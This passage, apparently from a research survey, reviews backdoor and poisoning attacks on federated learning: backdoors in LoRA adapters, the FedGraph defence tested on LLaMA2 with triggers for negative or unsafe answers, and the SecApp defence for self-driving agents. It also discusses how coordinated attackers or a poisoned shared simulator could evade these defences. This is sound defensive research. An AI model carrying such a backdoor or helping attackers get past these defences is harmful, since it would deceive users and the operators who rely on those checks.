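A backdoor can also enter through an adapter. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of adapters, and users often merge one with a model after only a quick check. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably plant a backdoor in an adapter. A federated system that starts from a backdoored shared adapter could pass the backdoor to every client.

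Chen and colleagues tested a different threat, in which the starting model is clean and up to four of the ten clients are malicious. All ten took part in each of the 20 rounds. Their defence, FedGraph, assumes that malicious clients resemble one another because they share a goal, while honest clients' updates vary more. It links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It describes each client by its number of links, its distance from the others and how often it lies on the shortest path between two of them. A clustering step uses these three numbers to decide whose updates to discard.

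In one test, the attackers wanted LLaMA2 to respond negatively when the trigger appeared. The averages over five attack methods were:

| Defence | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | – | – | 68.1% |
| FLAME | 15.9% | 49.5% | 73.8% |
| FreqFed | 23.3% | 51.7% | 72.5% |
| FedGraph | 95.5% | 2.3% | 0% |

FLAME and FreqFed, which both cluster similar updates, did slightly worse than no defence. They removed about half of the honest updates, which gave the attackers' updates more weight. Strong random noise stopped every backdoor but also reduced the model's output to nonsense.

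According to the paper's abstract, FedGraph consistently reduces the ASR to below 10%, but the paper's results include an ASR of 21% for one attack that made LLaMA2 answer forbidden questions. In tests of such attacks without a defence, the model often complied as readily without the trigger as with it, so these tests measure a general loss of safety more than a backdoor.

A bigger concern is the quality of the models. With FedAvg, perplexity was 255,749, which is larger than the vocabulary size of any of the three models tested and therefore worse than guessing tokens at random. With FedGraph it was 353, far better but still very poor for a language model. It's hard to know whether the defence would work as well on properly trained models. A lone attacker's update would also have no other malicious update to resemble, and several attackers who knew about the defence could try to make their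 updates differ.

This result comes from one workshop paper, and its starting models had no backdoor. Li and colleagues tested inherited backdoors, but their clients retrained the whole classifier. Neither experiment shows how long a backdoor in $W$ would survive federated training with adapters. Such training never changes $W$, so it could only counteract the backdoor through the adapter's update, $BA$. Anyone who later removed the adapter would restore the original backdoor.

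### Federated reinforcement learning

In federated reinforcement learning, each client's agent learns in its own environment and sends the server a policy update. Updates from honest clients can vary even more than in ordinary federated learning, because each agent's actions affect the data it collects and its environment may change.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents to control a car's speed in different simulations of a US highway. Two of the ten were malicious. The main tests used attacks that make the policy worse in general and have no trigger. The researchers measured the share of more than 50,000 scenarios without a collision, leaving out those in which a crash was unavoidable. Without an attack, every method scored 100%. For seven of the attacks, the table shows how often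 each defence kept that perfect score:

| Defence | Attacks fully resisted, out of seven |
|---|---|
| None (FedAvg) | 0 |
| Krum | 3 |
| FLTrust | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 |
| FoolsGold | 4 |
| FedPG-BR | 4 |
| FLAME | 5 |
| DeepSight | 5 |
| SecApp (new) | 7 |

FLAME worked much better here than it did with language models. FedPG-BR did no better than trimmed mean, although it was the only one of the older defences designed for federated reinforcement learning. Whenever a defence failed, fewer than 15% of scenarios ended without a collision, and no defence had an intermediate result. An eighth attack, by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, reduced the share of collision-free scenarios to 13.7% with Krum and 7.1% with trimmed mean, while SecApp again scored 100%.

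SecApp keeps an update only if more than half of all updates lie within a set distance of it. It then finds the most central of these and measures how far it is from the previous round's result. It averages the updates whose distance from that result is at most $\lambda$ times as large. Against one attack, SecApp scored 100% with $\lambda = 10$ but less than 23% with 0.1, 1, 100 or 1,000. Without an attack, it scored 100% at all five settings, so an operator who tested it only with honest clients would not discover a bad choice of $\lambda$.

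These results provide little evidence about backdoors, because an attack that makes cars crash in most scenarios would show up in any test. Zhang and colleagues also tested three backdoor attacks and claim that SecApp works against targeted attacks too, but backdoors are a small part of their study.

*Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also deals with general damage. Its attack is designed to get past FedPG-BR's checks on direction and size while changing the direction of the joint update as much as possible. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) is one of the few papers on backdoors that several learning agents plant together.

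Federated agents can also learn a backdoor if they all train in the same developer's simulator. With a simulator like the one in the Daze attack, each honest client would learn the backdoor from its own training and send an update that agreed with the others. SecApp's majority rule would then accept the backdoored updates and might reject an update from a client that had used a clean simulator.
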